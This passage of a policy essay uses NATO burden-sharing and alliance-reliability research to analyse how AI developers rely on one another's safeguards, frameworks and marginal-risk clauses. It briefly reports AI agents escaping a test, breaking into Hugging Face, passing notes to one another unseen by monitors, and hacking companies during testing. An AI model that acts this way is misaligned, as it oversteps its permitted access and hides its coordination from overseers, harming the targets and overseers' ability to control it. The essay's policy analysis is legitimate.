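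The timing doesn't prove that nuclear strategy was the cause. Oneal (1990), in *The theory of collective action and burden sharing in NATO*, attributes the change to Greece, Turkey and Portugal pursuing private aims and to growing cooperation among the other European members. Sandler and Murdoch also predicted that free-riding would return as NATO took on peacekeeping and as only the largest allies bought the means to move forces long distances. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, found almost no sign of rich allies bearing poor allies' share of the burden until 2010, although allies' burdens had stopped matching their benefits after 2002.

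Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, object to measuring free-riding by comparing budgets. The United States had troops in 150 countries and most of the world's aircraft carriers, so it would probably have outspent Denmark even if Denmark had not free-ridden. They instead examined how each smaller ally's spending changed between 1956 and 1988 when American spending grew and when Soviet spending grew faster than American spending. They counted an ally as a free-rider if its two responses added up to less than one for one. Most of the smaller allies were free-riders, but the smallest did not free-ride more than the rest. Once they set Portugal aside, free-riding depended on distance from the threat, and allies close to a Warsaw Pact country did less of it.

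The definition is strict, since Belgium had little reason to match an American increase meant for Vietnam. But it does test how one member reacts to another's spending, which is the behaviour the theory is about. A low budget can have other explanations. Lanoszka argues in *Do Allies Really Free Ride* that European allies which appear to be free-riding today made a bargain with the United States during the Cold War not to acquire nuclear weapons. An ally that makes a concession its partner wants has given something in return for its protection, even though the concession never appears in a defence budget.

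### NATO since the invasion of Ukraine

In 2021, the year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, defence spending by Canada and the European allies was growing at 2.6% a year, according to Euronews (2025). In 2025 it grew by nearly 20% after inflation, and according to NATO (2026) it was 2.3% of those countries' combined gross domestic product (GDP), up from 1.4% in 2014. Their share of the alliance's spending rose from 30.3% in 2021 to 40.7% in 2025 and is projected to reach 42.7% in 2026, according to *Defence Spending* (2026), an analysis from the Estonian research centre ICDS.

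The United States still pays more than its share of income. It had 52% of the allies' combined GDP in 2025 and did 60% of their defence spending, according to Airforce Technology (2026). But it no longer has the heaviest burden. Bayer (2026), in *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP*, reports NATO's estimates for 2026:

| Country | Core defence spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| Lithuania | 5.33 |
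| Estonia | 5.1 |
| Latvia | 4.92 |
| Poland | 4.68 |
| Greece | 3.65 |
| United States | 3.17 |
| Germany | 2.69 |
| France | 2.22 |
| Portugal | 2.1 |
| Belgium | 2.0 |

In 2000, Sandler and Murdoch examined several possible expansions of NATO and concluded that admitting Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania would make burden-sharing noticeably more unequal, with large allies carrying more. They assumed that new members would keep spending the same share of GDP as before, but the three countries are now among the alliance's four highest spenders by that measure.

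Olson and Zeckhauser allowed for countries on an enemy's border to value defence more highly, but that isn't enough to explain Lithuania's spending. Its whole defence budget is tiny beside America's, so if NATO's deterrence protected Lithuania as surely as it protects Ohio, Lithuania could stop spending and be almost as safe. It must therefore get large private benefits from its own troops, who defend Lithuanian towns and would be there even if allied help came late or not at all. American pressure has probably played a part too. In 2025 NATO's leaders promised to spend 3.5% of GDP on core defence by 2035. But Portugal made the same pledge and spends less than half as much of its income on defence as Lithuania does.

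### Which safeguards work like an army?

The alliance model fits a safeguard if the developers' contributions add up and every developer benefits, no matter who contributed. Safety research comes close. If A finds a way to remove knowledge of weapons from a model without damaging its knowledge of vaccine research, and publishes the method, B and C can use it without leaving A with less of it. A report on how attackers disguise dangerous requests can warn every developer that reads it, and a good test of virology skills can be run on any developer's model with some adaptation. With other resources, each developer gets less as more developers share them. Few people are qualified to judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon, and while they are working on A's model they can't work on C's.

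For research, A and C could be the two allies in the example. C does none and A does 10 units, but they would have chosen 14 if they had decided together. The public would want even more, because neither company takes into account the benefit to most of the people the research protects.

Once NATO has troops defending Germany and France, defending Belgium costs almost nothing extra, and Belgium is safer without doing anything. A's filter gives C's service no such protection, and the weakest-link rule better describes the situation for informed attackers. NATO had a similar problem after 1967, when, according to Sandler and Murdoch, an ally that neglected its conventional forces could become the weak link that drew an attack.

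So C can reasonably rely on A's research into filters, but not on A's filter. A published method for blocking dangerous answers protects C's users only after C has built it into its own service, checked that it works there, and accepted the computing costs and some annoyed customers. C was probably hoping to avoid these burdens.

Developers also differ from allies in whether they benefit from one another's survival. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that a company in an industry with few firms gains if a competitor goes bankrupt, whereas an alliance usually wants more members. A and C share a danger, but they are also competitors. A may keep a testing method to itself because publishing it would save C money, so developers could share even less research than the alliance model implies.

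A could offer its methods only to developers that pay. This would give C a reason to contribute, and it is easier than excluding a country from deterrence. But if C refuses and A withholds the methods, C's model stays more dangerous than it needs to be, and its misuse could harm A's staff too. Olson and Zeckhauser describe the same weakness in a large ally's bargaining position. The large ally values the common defence most, so it loses most by withholding its contribution, and small allies know this.

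A's large safety team does not by itself show that C is free-riding, since A may have more users, a more capable model, or commercial uses for the same research. Plümper and Neumayer's method suggests looking instead at whether C responds to growth in A's published safety research by cutting back its own, or by failing to expand it as the models become more dangerous. C might also contribute in ways that don't appear in a research budget. By keeping its weights private, it may do more for everyone's safety than it would by publishing a few papers, much as the European allies Lanoszka describes contributed by not building nuclear weapons.

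### Why a developer pays anyway

A developer's safeguards can bring it private returns, just as Lithuania's army protects Lithuania whatever its allies do. The most obvious return is customers' trust. A hospital choosing between A and C may prefer the company that can show how it controls misuse, partly to avoid appearing in a news story about a poisoning. A's filter doesn't win C any of that business. But customers mostly pay for protection that they can see and that matters to them. A bank will ask whether a model leaks account details but may never ask whether the model could help a stranger culture a virus.

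Liability gives a developer a reason to care about people who aren't its customers, because it saves money by preventing harm that a court could make it pay for. The incentive is weakest for the largest catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it has. If an attack does $500 billion of damage, a developer with $20 billion in assets and insurance can pay at most 4% of that, and a start-up with $100 million can pay 0.02%. The start-up would have little more to fear from a pandemic than from an accident that cost $100 million. The injured people would also have to show that the attacker used a particular developer's model and that its help made a difference, which may be hard if the attacker used several models.

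Regulation can penalize missing safeguards before anyone is hurt. If a regulator can fine C for having no filter, or keep C's model off the market, C has to pay for a filter however good A's is. This avoids the start-up's problem, since losing access to a market is a serious threat even to a company with few assets. But the incentive depends on the quality of the rule, because a company may install the cheapest filter that passes inspection.

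All three returns favour safeguards that belong to one identifiable model. A customer, judge or inspector is much more likely to ask whether C had a filter than whether C did its share of the industry's research on filters. Free-riding should therefore be worse for shared research than for the safeguards on a company's own service. Similarly, *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels* (George and Sandler, 2024) found that, within their defence budgets, NATO allies free-rode most on equipment and less on operations, maintenance and personnel from 1991 to 2022.

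A regulator might correct this by requiring C to do 4 units of research. In the two-ally example, A would then cut its own research from 10 units to 6. The burden would be shared more fairly, but the total would stay the same and no one would be safer. Real companies are unlikely to adjust so exactly, and A's research may bring it private returns that it doesn't want to lose. But such a rule works better if A can't use C's contribution as a reason to cut its own. A filter requirement has less of this problem because C's filter doesn't protect A's service.

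### When a small developer should free-ride

Free-riding isn't always wasteful. Suppose a test of virology skills costs 3 to build, and is worth 5 to developer A and 1 to developer C. A will build it even if C contributes nothing, because it is worth more to A than it costs. If one test is enough, a second would add nothing, and C's use of A's test takes nothing away from A. Charging C a fee might be fairer, but it wouldn't add protection, and it could reduce protection if C skipped the test to avoid paying. It might even make sense for A to help C run the test.

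C may also be bad at research. Suppose a unit of research costs A 1 but would cost C, which has no biologists, 2. Then A should do all the research, even if the total is too small. It is efficient for C to leave the research to A, but it may be inefficient for C not to help pay for it. At 10 units, another unit done by A costs 1 and is worth 1.4 to the two companies together, so both would gain if C paid A 0.3 towards it.

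This excuse weakens as C grows. Once C has millions of users and a model close to A's, it can hire its own biologists, and its staff may notice kinds of misuse that A never sees. C's research would then no longer duplicate A's, so the other developers would lose out if C left the work to A.

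## How far can a developer trust others to keep their safeguards in place?

A developer that leaves some protection to others needs them to keep providing it. Governments have a similar worry about their allies, and Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, describes two risks they face. A country that depends heavily on an ally risks abandonment, meaning the ally may not help it in a war. Committing firmly to an ally creates a risk of entrapment, in which the ally drags the country into a war over something it doesn't care about. Steps that reduce one risk tend to increase the other.

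Suppose developer A closes its biology testing team because developer B has promised to keep sharing its tests. A year later, B runs short of money and stops sharing them. If A had only switched off a filter, it could switch it back on in a day, but hiring biologists again might take most of a year. In the meantime, A won't know how dangerous its newest model is.

Suppose A and B have agreed that neither will release a new model until both have passed a common test. B's testing runs late for reasons unrelated to safety, so A has to hold back a finished model while C, which never signed the agreement, takes its customers. This is entrapment, and it will make A's managers warier the next time somebody proposes a joint commitment.

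Snyder also notes that an ally may become more aggressive if it is sure of support. Likewise, if developer A promises to help clean up after any misuse of developer B's model, B has a little less reason to prevent misuse. A vague promise avoids this problem and gives a country more bargaining power over its ally, but a firm promise does more to deter an enemy. Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, stayed ambiguous in the summer of 1914 and gave Germany a clear warning too late to affect its decisions. Historians still disagree about whether a clear position would have prevented the war.

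### How often allies keep their promises

Political scientists have tried to measure abandonment by listing wars in which a country had allies and counting how often the allies kept their promises. The results range from about a quarter of the time to about three quarters.

Allies kept 74.5% of the alliance promises that a war triggered, according to *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000). Two studies from 1980 had found that allies honoured only 27% and 23% of alliances when war came. Leeds, Long and Mitchell thought these rates were odd because governments would have little reason to sign treaties that failed so often. They checked what each treaty required and counted only the promises that applied to the war in question. Many treaties covered only a named enemy or region, and some didn't oblige anyone to fight. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023)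 gives the example of SEATO, a Cold War pact in Southeast Asia. The United States had limited its SEATO obligations to communist aggression, so it didn't break the treaty by staying out when India attacked Pakistan in 1971.

Leeds and colleagues' study covered alliances only up to the end of the Second World War. In 2018 Berkemeier and Fuhrmann used the same approach for 1816 to 2003 and found that allies honoured their commitments much less often. Storm reports their rates as 50% for all commitments and 41% for promises of defence. Most of the difference comes from the added years. Storm's counts are consistent with allies having honoured 36 of 59 defence commitments before 1945 (61%) and only 6 of 43 from then on (14%).

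Storm gives good reasons to doubt that allies became so much less trustworthy. The method examines only alliances that end up in a war between states. An enemy is less likely to attack a country whose allies will clearly come to help, so the sample tends to leave out reliable alliances. War tested 53% of the defence alliances active before 1945 but only 19% of those active afterwards, and NATO is among the untested ones.

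The scoring is also harsh. An ally counts as having fought only if it sent at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 people in battle, so providing weapons, bases or warships isn't enough. By this standard, the United States has not honoured a single alliance commitment since 1945. Its supposed failures include the 1958 crisis, when China shelled islands held by Taiwan and the US Navy escorted Taiwan's supply ships.

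The newest estimate falls between the two. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) finds that, over two centuries, allies honored their commitments in about two thirds of the alliances that war triggered. It also finds lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but a few closely related cases account for that result.

These rates can't simply be carried over to AI companies, which aren't deciding whether to send soldiers to die. But they give a sense of how reliable a promise has to be before it can replace a safeguard. Take the earlier example of a DNA company whose checks let 20% of attackers through. Suppose it keeps its promise to check orders with probability r, and otherwise lets everyone through. Without A's filter, the attacker's chance of success is

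0.2r + (1 − r)

If the promise is as reliable as the alliances in Leeds and colleagues' study, that chance is about 40%, twice what A expected. If it is as reliable as defence promises were up to 2003, the chance is 67%. To keep the chance below 25%, A would need a promise that holds about 94% of the time, and no study has found military alliances to be that reliable.

Storm is right that wars make alliances in general look less reliable than they are, because enemies target the doubtful ones. But attackers who want a weapon will also look for doubtful safeguards. If A wants to know what happens when someone determined looks for a gap, the biased sample of alliances tested by war may be the better guide.

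*Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) finds, using treaties from 1816 to 1944, that a government is more likely to break its word if its power or its way of making policy has changed since it signed. Major powers and non-democracies, which probably suffer less for breaking promises, also break them more often. AI companies change much faster than countries. Within a year a developer can replace its chief executive, run out of money or pull far ahead of its rivals, and its promises may predate those changes.

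*International reputation and alliance portfolios* describes how governments sometimes accept unreliable allies and compensate by having several. This works because each extra ally is another chance that one will help. A can't get the same benefit by collecting promises from rival developers or from a dozen DNA companies, because the attacker needs only one of them to break its promise. A could instead add a different kind of barrier that the attacker must also get past.

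### What collective security requires

B's promise to share its tests is the sort of promise allies make. Getting C to keep its filters on would take collective security.

Inis Claude, an American political scientist sympathetic to collective security, thought it depended on many conditions. Nearly every country has to belong, or the offender can trade and find allies outside it. Power has to be spread widely enough that the others can overwhelm any single member. Members have to agree on what counts as aggression and respond almost automatically, even when the victim is far away and the aggressor is a useful partner. Claude eventually concluded that nobody should treat the full scheme as a serious possibility.

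Charles and Clifford Kupchan later set out a similar but shorter list of conditions. The other states together must be able to restrain any single state, and the major powers must have compatible ideas of an acceptable international order and some sense of belonging to one community. They preferred a more modest arrangement called a concert, in which a few major powers consult one another and act together when they can agree.

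The League of Nations tested the idea in October 1935, when Italy invaded Abyssinia (now Ethiopia), a fellow member. Within days the League's Council found that Italy had broken the rules, and about fifty governments agreed. They banned arms sales and loans to Italy, stopped buying Italian goods and stopped selling it some raw materials.

The League's sanctions did not cover oil, which the Italian army could hardly have fought without. The United States, the largest producer, had never joined the League, so Italy might have been able to get oil despite an embargo. Britain also left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. In December the British and French foreign ministers secretly agreed on a plan to give Italy much of Abyssinia, but the press found out and public anger in Britain forced them to abandon it. Italian troops took the capital in May 1936, and the League dropped its sanctions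 in July.

Britain and France held back mainly because they wanted Italy's help against Germany. What had happened was not in dispute, and Italy was not too strong to stop, since their navies could have cut off its army. Britain and France could then cite incomplete membership as a respectable reason for leaving out the sanction most likely to work.

John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, thinks such failures are built into the idea. Realists expect states to put their own security first. States can never be sure of one another's intentions, and he argues that the theory doesn't explain how they overcome the fear this creates. It also requires too much of states, which have to tell aggressor from victim, act against old friends, cooperate with old enemies and settle who pays. A country that gives up its own alliances because it trusts the system will be worse off if the system fails than if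 it had never trusted it.

The scholars who replied defended something less ambitious. Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin wrote that scholars like themselves, who think international institutions matter, had never endorsed the League's version of collective security and expect cooperation only where states have important interests in common. Ruggie, a political scientist at Columbia University, pointed out that after 1945 the United States chose to build the United Nations and NATO and to support European unification, over realists' objections. This shows that a very powerful country thought institutions were worth having, but it is weaker evidence for collective security, because NATO is an alliance against outsiders.

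The Kupchans argued that countries lose little by trying collective security. If some members fail to act, the ones most directly threatened will still band together, as they would have done anyway. This answers Mearsheimer only if the threatened countries have kept their armies. A developer can resolve the same dispute fairly easily by joining a pact against lax developers while keeping its own filter on. If the pact fails, the developer loses little more than the time it spent on it.

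### Could AI developers meet the conditions?

By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. They included G42 of Abu Dhabi and Cohere of Canada as well as the big American developers, but none was Chinese. A developer that stays out and offers a capable, unguarded model gives every informed attacker what they need, however strong the other developers' safeguards are. Collective security among states is different, because some scholars think it can survive a few members staying out as long as the rest are strong enough to deal with any aggressor. Switzerland, for example, could stay neutral in a war without making anyone else's army weaker.

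Laws can bind some companies that would never adopt safeguards voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act puts obligations on developers of the riskiest general-purpose models, and a foreign company that wants European customers has to take them seriously. California also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. But the threat of losing access to a market is weak against a developer that publishes its weights and doesn't need to sell anything there. People in Europe, and in countries with no such law, can still download the model from elsewhere.

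Italy's invasion was easy to judge because armies had crossed a border. It would be harder to agree that C had broken the rules. If C halves the number of questions its filter blocks, it may be fixing a tool that annoyed legitimate biologists, or it may be saving money. If it publishes its weights, it will say, correctly, that outside researchers can now examine the model. Developers that release open weights as a matter of policy would probably never join a pact that treated every release as a breach. They might join one that set limits on particular abilities, but someone would have to measure those abilities before each release, and the members would have to accept the result.

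Even an undisputed breach may go unpunished. A and B can't fine C. They can stop sharing research and warnings with it, which would make C's model more dangerous, or refuse to do business with it, in which case C may accuse them of breaking competition law. Some of the companies best placed to put pressure on a developer also own part of one. Google and Amazon have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft has done the same in OpenAI. A government that sees C as a national champion would have much the same reasons to be lenient as Britain and France had in 1935.

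Timing makes this worse, because no penalty can recover the copies once C has published its weights. Punishment is therefore useful only if C expects it beforehand, whereas sanctions can still hurt an army in the field even if they start six weeks late.

It is also hard to say whether any developer is too strong to restrain. A company that depends on others for chips, computing power and customers looks easier to restrain than a state with an army. But a developer well ahead of its rivals may not need their research or approval, and its safeguards would matter most. A small company with a few copies of its weights on public servers could be just as hard to control because it is so small.

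So developers acting alone seem unable to achieve full collective security. A concert of the leading companies is more plausible, because there are few of them and they deal with one another constantly. It could keep safeguards on the most capable models for as long as its members kept their promises, but it would do nothing about an open-weight release by a developer outside the group.

### What developers have promised

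Leeds and colleagues had to read the treaties before they could determine who had broken them. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has similarly examined the twelve companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, completed in December 2025, scores each framework against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

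A company that copied the best practices found anywhere among the twelve would score 54% overall.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: what the company will do about a risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: which risks it looks for | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: how much risk it accepts and how it measures it | 17% | 39% |

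SaferAI graded written commitments, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company keeps 18% of its promises. SaferAI warns that a company may do more or less than its framework requires. It also graded only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scores involve judgement. Low scores against aviation's standard are unsurprising, because aviation has had decades to write its rules. The gap between the median and 54% is more informative, because at least one competitor has already made a written commitment to each of the practices behind it.

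The frameworks' wording matters more than their total scores to someone deciding whether to rely on these companies. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why, and several measure their own risk against their competitors'.

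Storm describes the same habit in treaties. President Eisenhower was wary of binding commitments, and nearly all of America's two-country defence treaties only oblige each side to "act to meet the common danger" in accordance with its constitutional processes. A promise that loose is very hard to break, so a developer with an equally loose framework could have a perfect record of keeping its promises and still switch off the filter A was relying on.

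*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the provisions of OpenAI's April 2025 framework by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action from the company. It finds that the framework requests, but does not demand, tests of whether a model could help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or speeding up AI research. The chief executive or their appointee chooses the members of the internal safety group, can reject its recommendations and can decide without it. A committee of the board oversees those decisions.

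Some of this criticism is weak. One reason the researchers give for saying the framework requires nothing is that it is only a document, but by that standard no company policy or treaty could require anything. They also criticize it for prioritizing only 3 of 24 categories of AI risk, but many of the others, such as bias and environmental harm, have nothing to do with catastrophic misuse. The point about the chief executive is more serious. If one person can overrule the safety staff, then an outsider relying on OpenAI's safeguards is relying on that person and on whoever has the job next.

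### What developers have done

Until 2026, few people had thought to check whether AI companies had safeguards on the models they ran internally. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a September briefing by Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI, an AI policy research group. Chan said that these models often hadn't been through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed." He thought this might have contributed to some of the year's security incidents, but he didn't name any.

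OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged testing models without some of their safeguards. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said it had deliberately not enabled its safeguards for that test, and its report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic said its Claude models hacked three companies during testing while running without the monitoring and classifiers used on the public versions.

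These cases show how little A knows about B. When A's managers study B's filters, they are studying the public version. B may also be running a more capable model internally with fewer protections, and an employee could misuse it or a thief could steal it. There are ordinary reasons for switching safeguards off in a test, since a company that wants to know whether its model can break into a network won't learn much if the model refuses to try. The cases weren't catastrophic misuse, because nobody had set out to cause harm, and neither company had broken a promise about the service it sells.

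Developers have also held back when doing so put them at a competitive disadvantage. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training, for the second time in three months. A pause delays a new model's release while competitors carry on, so it is stronger evidence of a company's intentions than a paragraph in a framework.

Still, OpenAI stopped after something had gone wrong, and the danger was that its own agents would escape, which could embarrass the company and expose it to lawsuits within days. A weak biology filter might cause no visible trouble for years. The company also decided by itself when to stop and could resume whenever it chose. A competitor could reasonably conclude that OpenAI will stop when it is alarmed, but not that it will keep running a filter that seems never to catch anyone.

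### How to make reliance checkable

A could learn a good deal about B's filter by attacking it. Suppose B says that 5% of attempts get through, but the true figure is 60%. In 20 attempts, A would expect about 12 successes rather than the 1 that B's figure implies, so an afternoon of testing would expose the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic jointly evaluated each other's models in 2025, and any customer can run a rougher test if the terms of service permit it.

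Very strong safeguards are much harder to verify. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a tester needs about 3,000 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 1,000. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of attack the tester thought of and the version B was running at the time. A short test therefore can't support the claim that a safeguard lets through only 1 attacker in 1,000, which was the case in the earlier example where reliance looked most attractive.

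A also can't see from outside whether B's staff follow up suspicious accounts, how well B protects its weights or what it runs internally. An auditor with access to B's records and employees could check these things and compare them with what B has promised. At the end of 2025, the twelve frameworks provided for little such checking. Seven scored zero for internal audit, in which a company's own independent staff check its work. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in any detail. SaferAI found that independent oversight was largely absent.

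Outside auditors need specific commitments to check. If B's framework says it will add safeguards "as appropriate", an auditor can confirm only that B considered adding them. SaferAI asks companies to pair each level of danger with a required level of protection, so that an outsider can check whether the protection is in place. It also asks them to record changes to their frameworks and the reasons for them, because otherwise outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weakened commitment.

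The law provides some of this. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice have to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it isn't yet clear what a violation is. The size of the fine matters too. Suppose a filter costs B $10 million a year in computing and lost customers. B saves money by dropping it unless

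(chance of being caught) × (penalty) > $10 million

With a single $1 million fine, B still gains more than it loses, even if the state is certain to catch it. To deter B, an audit would have to lead to larger penalties, or to enough bad publicity that B loses some customers.

An audit also only checks safeguards at one point in time, so B can pass in March and switch the filter off in April. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for months with access to its models and staff, would have a better chance of noticing, and they could see internal models before the public does. But they may come to depend on the company's goodwill, or sign agreements that stop them from telling A what they saw.

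Even with access, evaluators may miss what they are looking for. Gioino reports that OpenAI's agents had passed notes to one another for months before they broke into Hugging Face. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable".

A's risk in relying on B depends largely on how quickly A would find out that B had stopped. If A can restore its own filter in a day and B has to give a month's notice before weakening anything, A can rely on B with much less fear of abandonment. If A has closed its testing team and needs nine months to rebuild it, a month's notice isn't enough. If B says nothing and A depends on a yearly audit, attackers could have up to a year to use the gap, and A can't take back any help they get in that time.

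## May a developer weaken its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker?

Developer A can ask developer B for notice before B switches off a filter, but A can't rely on developer C's filters, which were never strong. A's managers may want to weaken their own safeguards towards C's level. Some companies have reserved the right to do this through a marginal-risk clause, a provision in a developer's safety framework that lets it weaken safeguards when a competitor's comparable model has weaker ones. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies measured their own models' risk partly against competitors' models.

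### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, published in April 2025, has the most explicit clause. It applies when another developer has a model that crosses one of OpenAI's danger thresholds, "High" or "Critical", without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires of itself for that kind of danger, but only if

- it has rigorously confirmed that the other model is that capable and that poorly protected,
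- it judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- it publicly acknowledges the change, and
- it stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to prove it.

A developer will probably find it hard to confirm that a competitor's safeguards are weaker if the competitor keeps its weights private. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) that it was making major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It was arguing for shared standards and used a pause in training as its example, but a company that doesn't know its rivals' standards can hardly have confirmed that they are lower. Checking is much easier if C publishes its weights, because A can then download the model, test it on biology and see how quickly further training removes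 its refusals.

Public acknowledgement is meant to keep the company honest, but it may also help attackers. If A announces that it is weakening its filter because C's model is just as capable and worse protected, it tells attackers which model is easier to misuse. In the earlier example, an attacker who picked one of the three models at random succeeded 23% of the time, and an informed attacker succeeded 60% of the time. A's announcement could inform attackers who would otherwise have picked at random, even before A changed its filter.

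C's weak safeguards can also affect OpenAI's decisions when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. Before a release, OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether the planned safeguards are sufficient, and one factor is the "baseline risk from other deployments". The group estimates this risk by reviewing other companies' dangerous models and public evidence about their safeguards. None of the four conditions applies to this judgment. A weak competitor might therefore make a release with weak safeguards look acceptable from the start, and OpenAI would have made no reduction in safeguards that it had to acknowledge. The safeguards must still "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so a strict group could give the baseline very little weight, but the framework leaves that decision to the group and the executives the group advises.

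After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on August 18. The reasons it gave concerned monitoring, alignment and containment during training, not competitors' safeguards, so it's unclear whether the marginal-risk clause will survive. In late September the company was still working on a framework for its new practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December, which leaves the April 2025 clause in force.

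In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But on September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level for cyberattacks, apparently without having updated the framework.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, allowed only a narrow exception to its restrictions. Williams and colleagues quote it as covering an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could then loosen its own restrictions if AI would help to stop that actor, but only after consulting governments. A's reason for dropping a filter has little in common with this, because Anthropic would have been taking a risk to stop the reckless developer, whereas A merely thinks its filter is a waste of money.

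In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* introduced a much broader exception. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because the risk it added "would be small". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay more protective than the competitor, and it could act before the competitor's model existed.

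Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the exception, but its opening summary described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Someone who read only the summary would have thought the commitment was unconditional.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in effect since July 8. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that Anthropic "cannot commit" to following those recommendations unilaterally. The earlier permission to lower a required safeguard is gone, largely because the policy now has fewer unconditional requirements.

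The new policy is firmer than the old one on chemical and biological weapons, however. For models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known weapons, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections. These include classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers, and continued testing for ways to bypass the classifiers. Anthropic may change the details, but any replacement must be at least as robust. C's weak filter could have been a reason to lower these protections under the 2024 clause, but it isn't one under version 3.4.

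This promise has gaps. For models that could stand in for one of the few specialists able to design a new weapon, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as the existing ones, covering more uses. It recommends a considerably stricter standard for the industry, under which even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to succeed, but doesn't promise to meet that standard alone. Meeting it would probably require security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by the research institute RAND. The policy's table of dangers also has no separate row for cyberattacks on infrastructure, so a power company gets no equivalent of the promise about biology. And Anthropic's board can change the whole policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of its directors.

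### What Anthropic must do before using a marginal-risk argument

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report has to estimate the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and to admit when a model poses a significant risk even if it adds little to what competitors' models already pose. Extra duties apply if Anthropic concludes that the industry's absolute risk is high and defends going ahead partly on the ground that its own share is small. It then has to set out

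- what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards,
- how the comparison affected its decision,
- what benefits it expects from keeping its models available or building better ones, and
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report. If the marginal-risk argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve it too. This is a better check than anything in OpenAI's clause, since some of the people who have to agree are not responsible for getting the model released. However, the policy doesn't define "major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of interpreting the policy. One of the two people who normally approve the report may therefore also decide whether the board and the Trust have to approve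 it. Using the argument doesn't automatically trigger an outside review, although the Trust can ask for one.

An appendix adds three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
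| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay as needed to do so |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

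Suppose A adopted this appendix, and A, B and C all had highly capable models. If B's protections were excellent and C's were poor, neither commitment to delay would apply, because A would not be in the lead and not every competitor would have strong protections. One lax developer is enough to release A from both commitments, so the appendix reproduces the weakest-link rule. A might still copy one of B's safeguards under the last commitment, if doing so was not too burdensome.

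Missing information also has opposite effects at the two companies. If OpenAI can't find out how well C protects its model, it can't use its clause and has to keep its safeguards. If Anthropic can't find out, it isn't obliged to match its competitors, because that commitment requires "strong evidence". Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, which may reassure people who already trust Anthropic but probably won't reassure others.

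### Looser clauses at other companies

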